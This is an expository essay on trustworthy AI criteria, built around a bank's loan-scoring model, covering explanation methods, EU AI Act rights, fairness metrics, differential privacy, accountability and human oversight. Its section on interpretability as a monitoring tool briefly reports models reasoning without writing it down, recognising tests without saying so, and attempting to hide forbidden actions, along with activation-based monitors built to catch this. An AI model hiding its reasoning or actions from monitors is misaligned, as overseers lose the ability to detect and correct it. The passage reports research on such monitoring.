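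None of the three items can replace another. The applicant can't learn from the weights whose past loans the model learned from. If she receives them as a plain list of reasons, she may not even learn that a model was involved, since a loan officer could have written the same list. The auditor could know every dataset and setting and still be unable to say why the applicant scored 60. Li and colleagues similarly write that facts about a system's creation often don't reveal its mechanism, which is why some developers also log what a system does while it runs. The notice gives neither the applicant nor the auditor any detail.

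This matters most for the European guidelines because their transparency heading is so broad. A bank that keeps good records and gives customers a clear notice has covered two of its three parts, even if it never explains why it refused an applicant.

### What attribution methods calculate

Li and colleagues divide explanation techniques into two groups. Some models, such as small decision trees and linear regression, are explainable by design. More complex models have often performed better in industry, and researchers explain them with post-hoc methods, which analyse a finished model from its inputs, outputs and sometimes its intermediate results. Feature weights usually come from post-hoc attribution methods, of which SHAP is one of the best known.

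SHAP compares the applicant with a reference, normally a large set of other people. For simplicity, suppose the reference is one typical applicant and only income and debts differ. The bank runs the model on every combination of the two people's incomes and debts.

| Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 74 |
| Hers | Typical | 68 |
| Typical | Hers | 70 |
| Hers | Hers | 60 |

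The effect of her income depends on whether her debts are already in the calculation. SHAP takes the average over both orders:

income: ½ × [(68 − 74) + (60 − 70)] = −8

debts: ½ × [(70 − 74) + (60 − 68)] = −6

The weights add up to −14, the gap between her score and the typical one. With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which her answers could replace the reference answers.

This explanation is precise, but it probably doesn't answer the applicant's question. Li and colleagues note that refused applicants want to know both why they were refused and what they can do to qualify. The table shows that if she reduced her debts to a typical level, she would score 68 and get the loan. But from a weight of −6 for debts, she might conclude that she would reach only 66 and still be refused. Her estimate would be wrong because the weight is an average over two situations, only one of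 which is hers.

The bank needs a counterfactual method to find out what would change the decision. This method searches for altered applications that the model would approve. Zhong warns that the person may not be able to make a change that alters the prediction. For example, an applicant would find it hard to follow the advice to "have typical debts" and could not follow the advice to "be ten years older".

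The weights also depend on the reference. If the bank compared her only with people it had approved, the same model and application would probably give different weights. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's responses and fits a simple model to them. Its result depends on how the original model behaves on those copies, some of which may be unlike anything in its training data.

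The simple model only approximates the original, and researchers call the agreement between the two "fidelity". If a decision tree matches the bank's model on 930 of 1,000 applications, for the other 70 it gives reasons for decisions that the model did not make. An applicant who receives a rule can't tell from the rule alone whether the bank used it to decide or fitted it afterwards.

### What the AI Act requires

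Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as a bank that buys a model, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions for use must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output. The article thus uses the ideas of transparency, interpretability and explainability, but the Act's list of definitions includes none of them. The information goes to the bank, so the article gives nothing directly to the people who apply to it.

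According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, the applicant has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The bank must provide these explanations as the deployer, even if another company built the model. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects her similarly strongly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

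The right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring. The law firm Steptoe summarises the main exception as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. EU or national law can create other exceptions. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, so a general notice on the bank's website may not be enough.

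Article 86 describes an explanation of the model's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision, which an attribution method does not produce. Suppose a loan officer reviews every application that scores between 60 and 67, and refuses one after looking at the applicant's payslips. SHAP can divide the model's score among the applicant's answers, but it has no information about the officer. Its weights therefore leave out the model's role in the procedure and may leave out some main elements of the decision. They could still help the bank work out which answers mattered, so they are better seen as raw material for an explanation.

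It is less clear how much detail the bank must give. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right and argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Steptoe similarly describes the explanation as a foundation for exercising one's rights. By that standard, the bank should probably tell the applicant what income it recorded for her, because a weight of −8 for income doesn't show whether she earns little or the bank left a digit out of her salary.

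Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Lawyers had long disputed whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, provides it for automated decisions. In a commentary shortly before the Act's adoption, AlgoSoc pointed out that if the GDPR does, the new article's added value is questionable, though it could still be useful. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR right in February 2025, when it held in a case about an automated credit check that people can ask for the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not a sufficient answer. Article 86 will probably matter most where the GDPR right doesn't apply, such as when an officer makes the final decision with the help of a score.

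### Interpretability as a monitoring tool

At companies that develop large language models, "interpretability" often refers to research that users never see. Researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a request and producing an answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how the team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but had moved by December 2026 towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

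Models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who reads only the text may miss a problem, which is one reason Lindsey's team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates misbehaviour after it happens, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

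*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that uses two language models. One is trained to describe an activation in words, and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. The tool's makers call these descriptions explanations. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description carried more information about the activation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the tool and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although this did not appear in its written output.

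The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Brundage and colleagues (2020) similarly treated interpretability as a mechanism for auditing and assessing risk. This has little in common with NIST's version, in which a user learns what an output means. If a bank built its loan assistant on Claude, a monitor might alert Anthropic's staff to suspicious activity, but a refused applicant still wouldn't know the reason for the refusal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift at Google DeepMind similar to Anthropic's,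 away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that the team could solve directly.

### An attempt to unify the methods

Attribution weights, counterfactuals and descriptions of activations have so little in common that one framework may not be able to cover them all. Zhong's attempt at one, from October 2026, describes any explanation method as a combination of five operations: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, running further analysis, and selecting and wording the result for a particular audience. Each claim in the explanation carries a record of its source, assumptions and limitations.

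For the refused applicant, the bank would record what "income" means on its form, note her score of 60, calculate the SHAP weights and write a letter. It could skip interpreting the model, since the general version of SHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The bank would add a note about the reference applicant to the weight of −6 for debts, so an auditor could see what the number depends on.

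The record is especially useful if a language model writes the letter. Paterakis and colleagues propose AI agents that adapt explanations to each user, and such an agent could easily add a plausible but unsupported reason. Under Zhong's rules, the agent may only put recorded claims into words, and any new claim needs its own evidence first.

Zhong also redefines the two disputed terms, with interpretability as how far an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account that makes an outcome understandable. If a bank uses a model to refuse an application, an engineer interprets the model, the bank explains the refusal, and the applicant interprets the explanation. These definitions seem clearer than "how" and "why" because they depend on who is doing what. But they also add another pair to those already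 in use, and researchers who use the older ones have no obligation to switch.

The framework covers ten families of methods, which is good evidence that it is flexible. It doesn't establish that any particular explanation is faithful to the model or that the recipient understands it, as Zhong acknowledges. Zhong ran no user study. Zhong also classified the methods alone, including in a closer comparison of three chosen for their variety, so nobody knows whether two people would classify the same method the same way.

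Some explanations will also have gaps that the framework can only mark as unresolved. If the loan officer refused the applicant partly on a hunch and wrote nothing down, there is no source to record, but the bank must still tell her the main elements of the decision.

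## Fairness and privacy

Fairness and privacy have exact mathematical definitions, and engineers can test or prove that a system meets them, whereas explainability still lacks an agreed metric. The guidelines treat fairness and privacy as people's rights to be free from discrimination and to have some control over information about themselves. A bank can violate one of these rights with a model that meets the corresponding definition, or respect the right with a model that doesn't.

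### Three definitions of a fair loan model

Suppose the bank's 1,000 applicants form two groups of 500, A and B, such as men and women or two ethnic groups, and that more people in group A than in group B would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 300 | 200 |
| Approved | 300 | 200 |
| Approved and would repay | 270 | 180 |
| Approved but would default | 30 | 20 |
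| Refused but would repay | 30 | 20 |

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of each group:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).

Equal opportunity considers only the people who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as giving these people the same chance of a loan in both groups:

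P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B).

Equal precision, which many papers call predictive parity, considers only the people the bank approved. The same share of them should repay in each group:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B).

The model meets the second and third definitions but not the first. It also has unequal false-positive rates, meaning it approves different shares of the people who would default.

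| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 300/500 = 60% | 200/500 = 40% |
| Share of repayers approved | 270/300 = 90% | 180/200 = 90% |
| Precision | 270/300 = 90% | 180/200 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | 30/200 = 15% | 20/300 = 6.7% |

Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter condition, equalised odds, which requires equal false-positive rates as well as equal opportunity. The bank's model fails this condition, but it is hard to say which group is disadvantaged, because group A's defaulters are more likely both to get a loan and to end up with a debt they can't repay.

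The bank can calculate approval rates and precision from its ordinary records. The other two measures require it to know which of the people it refused would have repaid, which it could perhaps learn by lending to a random sample of them. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that statistical parity is widely used where the true outcomes are unavailable. A bank may therefore choose which metric to report based on the data it has rather than on what suits the decision.

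### Why one model can't satisfy every definition

The unequal false-positive rates are not a flaw that better programming could remove while leaving everything else as it is. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an equation that holds for each group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the bank, FPR is the false-positive rate, p is the share of applicants who would repay, PPV is the precision, and FNR is the share of repayers that the model refuses. The numbers from the table give

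A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 15%

B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 6.7%.

If precision and the share of repayers approved are equal across groups but the groups repay at different rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false-positive rates must differ. The exception is a model that never approves anyone who would default, since both false-positive rates are then zero.

The bank could equalise the false-positive rates by approving 45 of group B's defaulters instead of 20. But precision in group B would then fall to 180/225, or 80%, and the bank would make 25 more bad loans. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in shifting such costs to the decision-maker because the bank then has a reason to collect better data and predict more accurately for everyone.

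*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for models that give each person a probability. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration: of the people in each group whom the model gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% should repay. The second is that repayers should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that defaulters should too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the model predicts perfectly. Satisfying all three approximately still requires the data to be close to one of those two cases. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so the bank would face the same limits if it went back to human loan officers.

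Both papers respond to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis shows that both claims could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk labels were equally accurate for both groups had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

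Despite this result, some fairness criteria can be met together. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal opportunity and equal precision can both hold even when the groups differ, as in the loan model, although false-positive rates are then unequal. Statistical parity and equalised odds conflict in yes-or-no decisions when the groups differ, but *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can coexist under very specific conditions when decisions have more than two outcomes.

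*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a fairness measure according to what the decision does to people. Equal false-positive rates matter when a court decides whom to detain, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to all patients needs calibrated scores. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. It notes that reoffending rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups, so anyone who demands equal false-positive rates by race has to decide whether to demand them by sex too.

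Statistical parity has problems of its own. If each group had 500 applicants, and a perfect loan model would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, approving 50% of each would mean refusing 50 people who would repay and approving 50 who would default. Hardt and colleagues add that a bank could satisfy parity by assessing group A properly and choosing from group B by lottery, as long as the percentages matched. Parity is easier to defend if the difference in repayment came from past unfairness, such as lenders charging group B higher interest, because even perfect predictions would then carry that unfairness into new decisions.

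### What a single number can hide

Many audits calculate a single gap between groups and compare it with a fixed limit. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that this is unreliable for small groups. If the bank's model would approve half of all people in a group and 20 of them apply, the measured approval rate will be off by at least 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time by chance alone. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and can show when there is too little data for a verdict.

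Small groups matter because a system may be unfair only to people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply to the bank, and it approves 60% of Black men and white women but only 40% of Black women and white men. It approves half of all men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so separate checks for sex and race would find no difference. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result.

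Reducing a decision to yes or no can also hide a difference between groups. If the bank lends to half of each group but charges most borrowers in group A 5% interest and most in group B 12%, the approval rates are equal and don't show the difference in interest. Grazioso and colleagues have developed metrics and software for decisions with several outcomes, such as credit tiers, so auditors can measure the bank's actual decision.

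Equal outcomes can also come from unequal treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel out. One check is to train a second model to predict each person's group from explanations of the first model's decisions, such as SHAP weights. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, whatever their approval rates.

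### Three meanings of bias

People often call unfair models biased, but "bias" has at least three meanings in machine learning, and only one is about fairness.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a model make predictions about cases outside its examples. The bank's model might rely on the assumption that people with similar incomes and debts behave similarly. Removing all inductive bias would make the model useless, because it could not make predictions for anyone whose exact details were not in its records.

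Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. For example, a bank's records show repayment only for the applicants it approved. If those people are more likely to repay than the average applicant, a model trained on these records will probably overestimate how many applicants would repay.

Grazioso and colleagues use "bias" to mean social bias, a systematic and unfair tendency to disadvantage some people. They follow an older account in which such bias can come from society, technical choices or the setting in which people use a system. They treat discrimination as a separate, legal concept. Bias can cause discrimination, but not all bias is illegal.

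A model can have one kind of bias without another. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that a model trained on representative data can still put one group at a disadvantage, and that COMPAS does so. A loan model that overestimates everyone's chance of repaying by five points is statistically biased but may favour nobody. Reducing one kind of bias can also increase another. If a bank adds five points to every group B score to make up for past discrimination, it may reduce social bias, but it deliberately makes accurate scores statistically biased. A vendor that says it has "removed bias" should therefore say which kind.

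### Fairness as a right

The European guidelines call for much more than equal rates. According to the European Commission's summary, AI systems should be accessible to everyone, regardless of disability, and their makers should involve the people concerned throughout a system's life. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord divide fairness into a substantive side, which protects people from discrimination and stigma, and a procedural side, which lets them contest decisions.

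None of this changes the numbers in the bank's tables. If a blind woman can't fill in the online form, she isn't one of the 1,000 applicants, and every fairness metric stays the same. The metrics also don't depend on whether the bank asked anyone from group B how the form should treat irregular income, or on whether the 20 group B repayers it refused can appeal.

Discrimination law also differs from the metrics in taking into account whether there is a good reason for a disparity. Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed European case law and found that judges decide most of the important questions case by case, including which groups to compare, how serious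 a disadvantage must be and what evidence counts. Courts have seldom used statistics and have no consistent threshold for an illegal gap.

The same loan figures could lead to different conclusions under different tests. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's is a warning sign. Group B's approval rate is two-thirds of group A's, so it would be a warning sign if the rule applied to loans. Some European courts have implicitly considered whether the protected group makes up most of the disadvantaged people, and Wachter and colleagues report that the threshold is typically 80% or 90%. Group B makes up only 60% of the people refused, which is below that threshold.

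A disparity also does not decide a discrimination case by itself. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen job applications, explains that US employers can defend a disparity by showing that it comes from job-related criteria and is necessary for the business. European defendants can argue that a rule pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means, though Wachter and colleagues think purely economic reasons are unlikely to be enough.

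Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard piece of evidence and leave the final judgement to the courts. An analyst compares the groups as a whole and then again among people who are alike in some relevant respect, which for the bank could be steady income.

| Applicants | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 280 of 400 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
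| Irregular income | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| All | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Among people with the same type of income, the groups do equally well, so type of income accounts for the whole gap. The bank would say this shows it did not discriminate. A court might still decide that the income rule is itself discriminatory if, for example, group B consists of women, who work part-time more often, and the bank's form counts part-time pay as irregular. Grazioso and colleagues also warn that comparing people who share a trait closely linked to the protected one can mask a disparity.

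The European pensions case *Bilka* shows how much an assessment of fairness depends on which people are counted. A company had excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. In its defence, it said that women received 81.3% of the pensions but made up only 72% of the staff. The complaint was about the workers who did not receive pensions, whom the 81.3% figure did not cover.

### Whether fairness metrics protect the right or replace it

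Metrics can detect discrimination that nobody would otherwise notice. A woman who hears an employer say that he doesn't hire women knows she has grounds to complain, but an applicant refused by a model sees only her own result and can't tell how the model treated everyone else. Wachter and colleagues therefore want systems to produce statistics routinely, as an "early warning system". *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* points out that software can calculate such measures automatically. The statistics can also help someone who goes to court, because under EU law a disparity may be enough to presume discrimination, and the defendant would then have to prove that it had not discriminated.

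Formal definitions have also made disagreements about fairness clearer. The impossibility results showed that even a careful developer generally cannot make a tool fair in every sense, so courts and developers were choosing between kinds of fairness, whether they knew it or not. This was easy to miss before the COMPAS dispute.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring systems, notes that EU law generally refers to a right to non-discrimination rather than to "fairness". A court could find a system discriminatory even though it passes a fairness metric, or accept a system that fails the metric if the disadvantage is justified and proportionate. The paper still describes metrics as valuable for identifying risks.

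Metrics can also rest on an unstated view of equality. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes two principles behind discrimination law: avoiding sorting people by protected traits, and dismantling hierarchies between groups, even if that means taking those traits into account. It says machine learning has concentrated on the first and neglected the second. If the bank used a lower cut-off score for group B, supporters of the second principle might approve, while supporters of the first would object. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan, 2023) finds that lawyers also leave such assumptions unstated.

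Whether a separate cut-off is legal depends on the country and the trait. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) gives the example of India, whose law protects people from caste discrimination but has no specific protection for age. A US law on age discrimination in employment protects only people over 40. A toolkit that treats "group A" and "group B" as interchangeable labels will not account for these differences.

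Grazioso and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't specify how providers should measure bias, which makes it important who chooses the metric. The bank could truthfully advertise equal opportunity and equal precision without ever mentioning the approval rates of 60% and 40%. Wachter and colleagues worry about this kind of selection. Requiring every lender to publish the same set of statistics would make such selection harder, and judges could still decide how to interpret them.

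*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reports that researchers use "diversity", "non-discrimination" and "fairness" interchangeably, and that fairness has the most developed numerical criteria of the European requirements. The same requirement also includes accessibility and the chance to take part in design, but a reader who sees many fairness metrics could easily assume that they cover all of it.

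### Differential privacy

Privacy's best-known mathematical definition, differential privacy, limits how much the output of an algorithm can depend on any one person's record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be an algorithm that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs. A common looser version adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side.

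Under differential privacy with ε = 1, no result can be more than e^ε, or about 2.72, times as likely with a customer's real record in the dataset as with a made-up record in its place. If the made-up record would give a 1% chance of a publication that leads an insurer to raise the customer's premium, the real record can increase that chance to at most 2.72%. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The factor is about 1.11 with ε = 0.1 but about 22,000 with ε = 10, so a company that calls its system "differentially private" without stating ε has promised very little.

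The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose the bank wants to publish how many of its borrowers defaulted. Changing one person's record changes this number by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the bank can add noise that moves the number by about 1 on average. It might publish 51 instead of 50. When training a model, engineers can limit how much each record affects each step and add noise to that step. The risks from separate releases add up. If the bank publishes two results, each with ε = 1, the guarantee for the pair is ε = 2, and the factor rises to 7.4.

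The definition doesn't prevent a model from learning general patterns. If the loan records show that taxi drivers often default, the model may refuse a loan to a taxi driver whose own data it never used.

The definition of differential privacy also doesn't cover how the bank obtained the data. Suppose the bank buys the spending records of 10,000 people from a budgeting app that never asked their permission, and trains a model on them with ε = 1. The model satisfies the definition, but those people have lost control over who sees their spending, and the bank's staff may be able to read the original records. A bank that had every customer's informed consent but added no noise would respect their choice and could still fail the definition.

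### Privacy, data governance and security

Buying the spending records would conflict with the European guidelines, because the guidelines pair privacy with data governance. The requirement, as the European Commission summarises it, covers the quality and integrity of data and "legitimised access" to them. McCormack and Bendechache read it as including openness about which data an organisation collects, how it uses them and who can see them. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord add that the data should be relevant to the model's purpose.

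Data governance covers more than privacy. If the bank records someone's salary with a digit missing, it has poor data governance even though it has revealed nothing about her. The guidelines list data governance beside privacy, but in the AI Act it also provides much of the protection for fairness, through the duty to look for bias in data.

Mechanism lists include techniques that protect data at particular points, such as the secure hardware and federated learning that Brundage and colleagues recommend. In federated learning, each phone or organisation sends a central server only its changes to the shared model. Researchers have reconstructed training data from these changes alone, so developers often add encryption or noise.

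| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | A person's record, from anyone who studies the output | Whether the bank should have the data, and who can read them |
| Federated learning | Raw data, by leaving them with their holders | What the changes and the finished model reveal |
| Secure hardware | Data while a computer processes them | What the output reveals, and whether the processing is legitimate |
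| Data governance | People's interest in who collects their data, how accurately and for what use | Whether the finished model leaks information |

Privacy also differs from security, which concerns malicious attacks. If the bank secretly sells its customers' records to an advertiser, it violates their privacy even though its security measures worked. An attacker who shuts down the loan website without seeing any records breaches security but not privacy, while one who steals loan records breaches both.

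Some lists still combine security and privacy. *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) makes "Security & Privacy" one of its three pillars, while Kennedy-Mayo and Gord put them in separate rows when they compare guidelines. Combining them is understandable for federated learning, where a dishonest participant might both spy on other people's data and corrupt the shared model. But a bank that keeps out hackers could get a good combined score even if it secretly sells customer data to an advertiser.

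### What a privacy guarantee is worth

Unlike a privacy policy, differential privacy provides a guarantee that holds whatever else an attacker knows. Deleting names, by contrast, may not protect a customer whose neighbour knows her age, street and employer. An expert can also check the proof and the program, and add up the total ε across everything the bank publishes. This is about the best evidence the bank can offer that its published statistics reveal little about any one customer.

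Problems arise when people treat "private" in the mathematical sense as the whole right to privacy. The bank could even use a low ε to justify collecting more data, on the grounds that its model protects everyone. Neither the mathematics nor the GDPR determines which ε is acceptable, so somebody at the bank has to weigh the risk to customers against the model's accuracy, much as somebody has to choose a fairness metric. Tests of finished models also cover only part of that right. The 2025 benchmark by Huang and colleagues scores language models on privacy, but a model that never reveals a phone number may still have been trained on data that its developer had no right to use.

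Protecting privacy can also make fairness harder to measure. To calculate the rates for groups A and B, the bank has to know who belongs to each. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about ethnic origin and health, but not sex or age, so the bank may find it easier to check for sex discrimination than for racial discrimination.

*Co-designing for Compliance* addresses this problem with secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their data. The bank could contribute its decisions, another organisation could contribute the applicants' ethnic groups, and both would learn only that the approval rates were 60% and 40%. If they also added noise to the number of approvals, with ε = 1, the noise would change the approval rate for a group of 500 by about 0.2 percentage points on average. For a group of 20, it would change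 the rate by about 5 points, on top of the chance variation that already makes small groups hard to judge.

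## Accountability, auditability and human oversight

The bank can measure the gap between its approval rates for groups A and B precisely and still do nothing about it. Whether it acts depends on who at the bank has to answer for the gap and who can make them answer. These are facts about people and organisations, so accountability fits awkwardly into lists of the properties of a good AI system.

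### Who answers, to whom and for what

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), repeats an account that traces accountability to bookkeeping in 1085, when William I of England made property holders report what they possessed for the Domesday Books. Citizens now expect the authorities to answer to them instead. Bovens adds that several languages, including French, German and Japanese, have no exact equivalent of the word and do not separate it from responsibility, which has probably made international guidelines harder to draft.

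Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, an auditor, a manager or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. In many countries an ombudsman can't formally punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting redress.

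Bovens includes consequences in the definition of accountability because an actor who faces none is just providing information. The consequences need only be possible, so a bank that never makes a serious mistake can still be accountable. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition.

*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) applies this definition to AI, with a loan as its example. The bank answers to the customer for the algorithm that assessed her creditworthiness. The data should not be discriminatory (the standard), she requests an explanation (the procedure), and the bank may revise its decision (the consequence).

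An engineer could not tell from inspecting a model whether the organisation using it can be held to account. Suppose two banks use identical copies of a model to assess loan applications, but only one is in a country where an ombudsman can reopen a refusal. The copies are equally accurate, robust and explainable, but a refused applicant can hold only that bank to account.

It can also be hard to identify the actor. If the model discriminates, the cause may be the vendor's training data, a programmer's error, the bank's misuse of the model, or several of these. Novelli and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands", and warn that nobody may feel obliged to prevent the harm. There can also be "many eyes", when customers, regulators and shareholders all judge the bank by different criteria. If these problems are handled badly, the result is either that nobody is accountable or that there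 are too many overlapping procedures.

### What the lists use instead

Most lists of trustworthy AI contain something close to accountability, but they tend to include only part of the relationship.

| List | Closest entries | What they provide | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toreini and colleagues | Auditability | Records and tools that help a third party question a model | Someone who must answer, and consequences |
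| Brundage and colleagues | Audits, audit trails, incident sharing | Evidence, questions and an auditor's judgement | Consequences, unless a regulator or customer supplies them |
| European guidelines | Auditability, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress | Evidence, questions and a way to put things right | A forum that can insist, since the guidelines are voluntary |
| NIST | Accountable and transparent | Information about the system and its outputs | A particular forum, and consequences |

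Toreini and colleagues recognise that the law requires more than records, pointing to accountability measures in the GDPR that let people challenge an automated outcome. The technologies they describe include records of where data came from and cryptographic tools that let outsiders verify a model's behaviour without seeing customers' data or the vendor's design. A vendor with such a tool could no longer refuse an audit by citing trade secrets, but nobody would have to carry one out. Liu and colleagues put auditability and accountability under one heading, which makes it easy to assume that providing one also provides the other.

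Brundage and colleagues are clearer about the limits of their list. They treat institutional mechanisms as foundational because people are ultimately responsible for AI development. They also want governments and standards organisations to align developers' incentives with the public interest, because verifiable claims are not enough on their own. In Bovens's terms, an audit provides an account and a judgement, but someone else has to impose the consequences.

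The European guidelines are the broadest of the four lists. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord explain the entry on trade-offs as dealing with tensions between aspects in light of the relevant values and interests, and redress as a way for people to contest outputs that affect them. Of everything in the four lists, redress comes closest to a consequence. But in the glossary of the expert group's later self-assessment list, which Novelli and colleagues quote, accountability may "fall short of legal consequences". Bovens would accept that if the bank risked something else, such as its reputation.

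NIST's pairing with transparency has a different weakness. Bovens objects that transparency does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by any particular forum.

### Logs without an officer, and an officer without logs

A model can be auditable without anyone being accountable for it. Suppose a software fault drops a digit from the salaries of 12 applicants, and a bank's model refuses all of them. The bank has complete logs, with the salary on each form, the salary that reached the model, the model version and the time of the refusal, so an auditor could find the fault in an afternoon. But nobody at the bank has the job of reading the logs, no outsider has a right to see them, and nobody faces consequences if the refusals stand.

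Suppose the bank keeps no logs but has put its head of lending in charge of the model. Customers know her name, she has to answer their complaints, and the board can dismiss her. If three of the 12 applicants complain, she can apologise and reassess them by hand, but she can't explain what went wrong or find the other nine. The board can't tell whether to blame her, the vendor or whoever wrote the software that copies salaries. Novelli and colleagues describe arrangements that lack one part of accountability, such as reporting, as surrogates for accountability. They quote an earlier author who calls the extreme case, in which a forum can punish but learns nothing, "purely coercive".

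Making the head of lending accountable still seems a better starting point than keeping logs. She could lose her job over the next fault, so she has a reason to start keeping logs, whereas a bank with good logs has no similar reason to appoint someone accountable for faults. Technical taxonomies that include only auditability cover the part that engineers can build and leave out accountability.

### Human oversight and why technical surveys leave it out

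Human oversight means that a person supervises a system while it runs and can step in. It differs from accountability mainly in timing, since an overseer acts before or during a mistake and an accountable person answers for it afterwards. The European guidelines list oversight as a separate requirement from accountability, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal and mathematical analysis of oversight, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose competent, trained overseers with the necessary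 authority.

An overseer does not have to take part in every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 of the EU AI Act with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" and seems to call for a human in each one. A bank could meet a literal reading of Article 22 by having an officer click "confirm" on every rejected application, but effective oversight requires more than a person's presence. The paper argues that an officer who watches the whole process and can intervene may protect applicants better than one who only confirms each rejection.

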